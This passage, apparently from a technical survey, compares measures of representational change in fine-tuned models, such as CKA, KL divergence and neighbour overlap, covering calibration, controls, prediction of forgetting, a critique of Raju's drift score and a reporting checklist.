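Gröger and colleagues used this shuffle-based calibration to test the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that more capable networks converge on a common representation of the world. Earlier evidence came partly from high CKA between image and language models. But more capable models tend to be wider, which inflates ordinary CKA when there are few inputs. They also have more layers, and researchers usually reported the best match among all pairs of layers, which rises by chance as the number of pairs grows. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues apply each shuffle to all layers at once, record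 the best match, and compare the reported best match with those from the shuffled data.

Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of image and language models on 1,024 images with matching text. Before calibration, the language model's capability correlated at 0.86 with linear CKA and 0.89 with Procrustes similarity. Calibration lowered these correlations to 0.45 and 0.39, but the correlation for shared nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. With ten neighbours, unrelated representations share only about 1% of them on this probe set, however wide the models are. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the models converge on which inputs are close to one another, but not on a common overall geometry. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, explain such conflicts between measures by how strict each measure is, and place neighbour overlap near the least strict end.

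Shuffling tests whether two representations are related, which is almost certain for a base model and its fine-tuned version. A calibrated score above zero therefore doesn't mean that nothing has changed, and the threshold can't replace a floor from repeated runs. Calibration still helps when there are few inputs, because the threshold is then higher. A raw score of 0.97 becomes 0.88 with a threshold of 0.75, but stays at 0.97 with a threshold of 0.05.

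The method also requires the inputs to be interchangeable. If a probe set contains ten paraphrases of each question, or many tokens from each text, shuffling inputs freely breaks up these groups and makes the threshold too low. Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffles that keep the groups intact.

### Negative and positive controls

A negative control is a change that leaves the model's outputs the same. A researcher can compare the base model with itself, then with a copy that has a rotated residual stream and weights adjusted to compensate. Fisher distance should be zero and CKA should be 1 in both cases, but the principal angles should be large after the rotation. If the scores differ from these values, the code probably has an error, such as reading the wrong layer or including padding tokens. Tonmoy ran similar checks on neighbour overlap. The overlap was exactly 1 for identical and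 for rotated embeddings, and it fell to the expected chance level when the inputs were shuffled.

In a positive control, the researcher makes a change of known type and size and checks that the measure detects it. The researcher can move the weights gradually from the base model's values to the fine-tuned model's and see whether the score rises along the way. Another option is to plant a behaviour similar to the one of concern, for example by training a copy to accept one class of dangerous request. If the measure cannot detect the planted behaviour on the chosen probe set, a score near the noise floor is only weak evidence that the real model has not acquired a similar one.

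Random noise in the weights is a poor substitute for training. Tonmoy used LoRA to fine-tune E5, a model that turns texts into vectors for search, and then replaced each update with a random one of the same rank and size. The trained updates lowered CKA to 0.884, while the random ones left it at 0.9998. The two sets of updates differed only in direction, so the trained ones must lie in directions to which the model's activations are unusually sensitive. Billa's equalised updates are another control, used to test whether the training procedure itself produced the pattern across layers.

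### Ranking measures by how well they track behaviour

Ding and colleagues proposed a general test in 2021. They collect representations that differ in some respect, such as the random seed, and score each on a behaviour, such as accuracy on some task. The most accurate representation becomes the reference. For each of the others, they compute its distance from the reference under the measure being tested, and the difference in accuracy. The measure's score is the rank correlation between the distances and the accuracy differences. The table gives their results for language models.

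| What differed | Behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and pre-training seed | Probe for film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Deleted components and pre-training seed | Probe for film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
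| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

CKA does best of the three when the layers differ, but worst when the components or the fine-tuning seeds do.

The third row is the closest to ordinary fine-tuning. It compares 100 copies of BERT-base, all trained from the same starting point to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies performed similarly on ordinary examples, but their accuracy on sentence pairs designed to mislead them ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. All three measures detected part of this difference, even though Ding and colleagues recorded activations only on ordinary examples.

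When behaviour is measured by a single accuracy figure, the method treats two models that each answer 80% of questions correctly as behaving identically, even if they fail on different questions. It therefore penalises a measure that correctly separates them. Comparing the answers question by question would avoid this.

### Which measures predict forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues asked which kind of change best predicts forgetting, the loss of old abilities during fine-tuning. They first trained a small network to recognise items of clothing and to name any digit with the same parity as a handwritten one. For an image of a 4, any even digit was correct. They then fine-tuned the network on the digit task alone, using several methods with about 500 runs each, and recorded how much accuracy it lost on clothing. For each measure of change, they fitted one quadratic curve to all the runs.

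| Measure of change | Share of the variation in forgetting explained ($R^2$) |
|---|---|
| KL(base ‖ fine-tuned) | 0.96 |
| KL(fine-tuned ‖ base) | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed absolute differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| Straight-line distance between probabilities | 0.56 |
| Change in weights, three versions | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Change in activations, two versions | 0.52 and 0.55 |

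Output change was measured on the digits, not on the clothing images that the network was forgetting. Changes in activations predicted forgetting less well because the same amount of change went with more forgetting under one training method than under another.

Shenfeld and colleagues support the result with an intervention. They worked out which correct digit labels would keep the network's predictions closest to its original ones, as measured by KL divergence. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning, although supervised training on other labels caused more.

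These results do not rank the four measures, because the study did not test Fisher distance, CKA, principal angles or Jacobians as predictors. Fisher distance would probably have performed about as well as KL divergence, since the two nearly agree for small changes. In a separate comparison on encyclopedia paragraphs, Shenfeld and colleagues used a version of CKA restricted to pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both models. It was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning, which indicated, as KL divergence did, that supervised fine-tuning changed the model more.

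The relationship is weaker in language models. Shenfeld and colleagues found an $R^2$ of 0.71 with a 3-billion-parameter model. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, or an $R^2$ of 0.27 for a straight line. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found that KL divergence tracked forgetting when training worked by trying random changes to the weights, but not when it used a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), the correlation was moderately positive on one dataset and often negative on another. However, each of these correlations is based on only six points, so any value between about −0.8 and 0.8 is compatible with chance.

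The choice of prompts may explain some of the disagreement. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the KL divergence on an old task's own texts sets an upper limit on the loss of performance on that task. KL divergence on the new task sets no such limit unless the new data resemble the old. This supports Springer and colleagues' choice to measure the loss of a skill on prompts that exercise it.

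### Similar drift with different effects

To test whether geometric measures can predict damage, Tonmoy changed E5 in several ways that moved its representations by roughly similar amounts. One training objective was retrieval, matching questions with relevant passages, which resembles E5's original training. The other was predicting masked words. The last two columns show the percentage-point change in a score for how high relevant documents rank in the search results. MS MARCO contains general web searches, and NFCorpus contains medical ones.

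| Change to E5 | CKA with original | Neighbours kept | MS MARCO | NFCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, LoRA | 0.884 | 60% | −2.1 | −1.4 |
| Retrieval, all weights | 0.854 | 57% | −2.8 | −1.6 |
| Random noise in the weights | 0.880 | 57% | −1.3 | −6.6 |
| Masked words, LoRA, Wikipedia text | 0.820 | 48% | −9.7 | −11.8 |
| Masked words, LoRA, MS MARCO text | 0.807 | 43% | −10.2 | −12.7 |

Tonmoy concludes that such measures detect change but do not predict its effect. The first and last rows support this only weakly, because their drift was only loosely matched and the more damaged model had also moved further. Ranking the five models by CKA gives almost the same order as ranking them by damage on MS MARCO, with only the first and third rows swapped. The rows do show that damage is not proportional to drift. From the first row to the last, 1 − CKA rises by a factor of 1.7 and the loss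 on MS MARCO by a factor of nearly 5.

The second and third rows are a better-matched pair. Both models kept 57% of their neighbours, and the noisy one had the higher CKA, so neither measure indicated that the noisy model would lose four times as much as the other on medical searches.

A similar experiment with BERT shows that large drift can accompany improvement. Training on masked words, BERT's original objective, left 84% of neighbours in place and raised the medical search score by 1.2 points. Training on retrieval left only 32% in place and raised the score by 16 points. Tonmoy had planned to compare two models with equal drift but missed the range set in advance by a wide margin, so this is not a matched test. It still shows that the size of a change does not indicate whether it is good or bad.

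Tests of behaviour can also mislead. Tonmoy trained linear classifiers on E5's embeddings to sort bank customers' questions by topic. With 2,000 training examples and a fixed penalty on the weights, accuracy was 63.5%. With 10,000 examples and a penalty chosen by cross-validation, it was 92% on the same embeddings. During fine-tuning, the weaker classifier improved to about 78% while the stronger one stayed near 93%. A researcher using only the weaker classifier would have reported that fine-tuning improved what the embeddings contain, when it had only made the information easier for a poorly trained classifier to find.

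### A close look at *The Geometric Canary*

In *The Geometric Canary*, Raju proposes a drift score that is supposed to detect more change than CKA while raising fewer false alarms than Procrustes distance. Each model gives a cosine distance for every pair of inputs, and the score is 1 minus the rank correlation between the two models' distances. Over 23 pairs of models, described as base and instruction-tuned versions, drift averaged 25.1% by this score and 12.9% by debiased CKA.

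The two percentages are on different scales, so the comparison does not show that one measure is more sensitive. When Raju added random noise to 16 language models, the new score was about 1.5 to 1.7 times as large as 1 − CKA at every noise level. Most of the near-doubling between base and tuned models therefore looks like a difference of scale. The Llama models are an exception, because scale alone does not explain their gap of 34.0% against 6.5%.

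The gap between CKA and the drift score is more likely to come from how they weight pairs of inputs than from rotation. The drift score's ranks count all pairs equally, while CKA gives most weight to pairs with large dot products. Raju's explanation is that CKA ignores rotation and the drift score does not. But the drift score uses all the coordinates, and rotating them preserves every cosine distance, so it ignores rotation too. A related score in the same paper does depend on rotation, because it compares random halves of one model's coordinates.

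Differences in the inputs may also have contributed to the measured drift. Raju applied a chat template wherever a model had one, so in some pairs the tuned model probably processed text that the base model did not, and the average over tokens included the template's tokens. One of the 23 pairs compares Pythia-1B with a version trained separately on the same data with duplicates removed, so it involves no fine-tuning. These two models differed by 3.5% by CKA, less than any other pair. This accidental control suggests that the drift in the other pairs is large, but it does not separate the effect of training from that of the template.

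Raju's score predicted damage about as well as the two older measures. Across 15 language models, the rank correlation with lost accuracy was 0.915 for Raju's score, 0.912 for CKA and 0.903 for Procrustes distance. Across 26 embedding models, the correlations were 0.927, 0.937 and 0.935, in the same order.

The claim that the new score detects drift earlier than CKA also depends on the measures' scales. Raju set the alarm at 5% drift for each measure and gradually added noise to the embedding models. The new score reached 5% before CKA in 19 of 26 models and never after it. This is expected, because the new score gives a higher drift reading than CKA at every noise level.

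The false-alarm rates have the same problem, and the paper gives two versions of them. A false alarm is a case where a measure indicates drift although accuracy has fallen by less than one percentage point. The text gives a rate of 44% for Procrustes distance and 7.3% for the other two measures, while a figure gives 38.7% for Procrustes distance and 6.5% for Raju's score. With the 124 cases mentioned in the figure, that would be 55 and 9 false alarms using the text's rates, and 48 and 8 using the figure's. The paper does not explain the difference. Procrustes distance has about six times as many false alarms in both versions, but a common threshold was bound to give it more, because small changes produce much larger values of Procrustes distance than of 1 − CKA.

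A fairer test compares the measures across every possible threshold, using the area under the ROC curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen damaged model gets a higher drift score than a randomly chosen undamaged one. It was 0.990 for Raju's score, 0.988 for Procrustes distance and 0.987 for CKA. At thresholds that gave each a 5% false alarm rate, Raju's score detected 90.2% of damaged models and Procrustes distance detected 85.4%. Anyone using these measures as alarms should likewise set each one's threshold from its own noise floor.

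Another of Raju's results shows that a measure validated on artificial data can fail on real data. The score that compares random halves of the coordinates was meant to predict how strongly a steering vector would affect a model. The correlation was 0.77 on sentences generated from a template but only 0.10 on real film reviews.

### What to report

A reader should be able to repeat the comparison and judge how much the choices mattered. For that, a report needs:

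- the exact versions of both models and the training that separates them
- the number and source of the probe inputs, any template around them, and how closely they resemble the fine-tuning data
- the layer, the point within it, the tokens, the pooling and the number format
- the details of the measure, such as the CKA estimator, the value of $k$ and the variance gap there, the direction of KL divergence and which model wrote the text, or the start and end points of a Jacobian
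- scores for every layer examined, and percentiles over inputs where the measure allows them
- the noise floor, how the researcher obtained it, and from how many runs
- the results of the controls, including any that failed
- the result under a second measure with different invariances
- a direct test of the behaviour in question
- which of these choices the researcher made before seeing the results

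Krishnagopal (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation*, follows much of this list, although the study concerns small networks trained from scratch. Krishnagopal measures how directly a representation moves from its starting point to its final state by dividing the total distance travelled between checkpoints by the distance from start to finish, so a straight path scores 1. The networks received ten numbers and had to report the signs of the first one, two, three or four. The average scores were 1.26, 1.61, 1.84 and 2.05, so paths became less direct as the answer depended on more of the inputs.

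Krishnagopal then tested whether the result was robust. Tasks with more signs also have more possible answers, so in a second version the network only had to determine whether the number of positive signs was odd or even. The order stayed the same whether training stopped at equal accuracy or after an equal number of updates. It also stayed the same when only every twentieth checkpoint was used. As a negative control, Krishnagopal rescaled the hidden neurons by factors between 0.5 and 2 and adjusted the output weights to compensate. This changed the scores by 2.4% on average, far less than the differences between tasks.

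The main analysis used the Bures distance, which compares the covariance matrices of the activations. Krishnagopal repeated it with the Frobenius distance between the same matrices and with $\sqrt{1 - \text{CKA}}$, which, unlike 1 − CKA, obeys the triangle inequality. The averages were in the same order under all three. All four tasks were in the expected order in 10 of 10 individual runs with the Bures distance, 9 with the CKA-based distance and 8 with the Frobenius distance. Reporting these counts is more informative than calling the result robust, because they show how often another distance would have changed the conclusion.
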